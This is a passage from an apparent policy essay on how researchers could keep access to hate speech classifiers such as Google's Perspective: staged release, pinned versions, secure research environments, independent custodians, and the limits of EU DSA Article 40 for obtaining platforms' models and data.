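A developer can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse. The developer of a hate speech classifier could first offer scores to testers who speak the relevant dialects, then give researchers the weights, and finally let anyone download them. To keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, the developer would need to announce in advance when each stage will end and what findings would delay the next one.

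Pinned versions, such as OpenAI's dated moderation model, are an easy improvement for a hosted service. If Google had offered pinned versions of Perspective, HELM's maintainers could have scored every language model with the same one. The provider could still correct biases in its current model while keeping the old one for replication.

For services without pinned versions, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the texts they scored and the date, so that others can rescore them. They also recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of sentences and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too. These precautions would have revealed the problem in HELM, but they don't help after a service closes.

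A secure research environment allows more thorough testing. The researcher works on a computer that the developer or a third party controls, runs experiments on the weights, and takes away only the results. This would allow nearly every test in the earlier table without giving anyone a copy of the model. Checking applicants, maintaining the computer and inspecting what researchers take away costs money, which makes sense for a classifier trained on private messages but not for one trained on public YouTube comments.

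An independent organization could keep classifiers available to researchers after a company leaves the field. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, began inside Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as a precedent and propose that three academic associations in computing and communication set up a permanent group that could take over tools their owners retire. The group could keep the old versions of Perspective and run them for anyone who needed to check a published result, even if Google did not want the weights made public.

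Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, which prevents their loss but leaves the company in control of access. Google could make the same promise about Perspective at little cost. Having an independent organization keep the model would be harder, because Google may not own all the necessary rights and someone would have to pay for the upkeep. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that research grants usually end long before the need for maintenance does, and they don't estimate what maintenance would cost.

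### Whether Article 40 reaches platforms' classifiers

The classifiers that platforms run in-house affect far more people than most public ones, and researchers know much less about them. Article 40 probably gives vetted researchers a right to data about these classifiers, but probably not to the models themselves.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for applications. Its examples of data that researchers can request include "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems and processes, including changelogs". A researcher could therefore reasonably ask for the scores that a platform's hate speech classifier gave to a sample of posts, the thresholds in force, and the dates of changes to the model. Users of Perspective never had a complete record of its changes.

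Model weights are not among the examples. Article 40, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, also treats regulators and researchers differently. Platforms must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms to regulators who ask, while vetted researchers get "access to data". A researcher could argue that weights are data because they are numbers in a file. The platform could answer that legislators dealt with algorithms separately and gave regulators the power to demand explanations of them. The platform seems to have the better argument, though a regulator or court might disagree.

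It is also unclear whether researchers could get a platform to run its classifier on their own test sentences. Tests like HateCheck would reveal a lot about the classifier's errors, but the scores would not exist until someone ran the model, and the regulation allows for cases where a platform cannot supply data because it doesn't exist. A request for scores the platform already holds would be more likely to succeed.

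Platforms can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds. Under the regulation, commercial concerns are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for example by requiring a secure environment. If a platform warns that disclosure would create a security weakness, the regulator has to consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the access conditions would prevent it. A platform could plausibly raise this objection about classifier thresholds, since knowing them would help people evade detection. A secure environment would be a sensible response.

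Article 40 does not cover classifiers from universities or small companies. It also gives researchers no obvious right to access Perspective, which is a separate service for developers rather than a very large platform.

The procedure has also been slow to produce results. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on May 20 that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained data. Before the procedure opened, 103 of the 116 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator planned to submit a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met platforms on May 19 to prepare for the first approved requests.

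Approval would not guarantee that platforms would cooperate. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency notes that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

Results based on non-public data may be hard for other researchers to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid sharing the data outside the approved team. A second team would then have to apply separately and wait up to 80 working days for a decision, or longer if the regulator needed more time. Regulators could shorten the wait by approving a replication team along with the original one and keeping the data in the same secure environment until both had finished.
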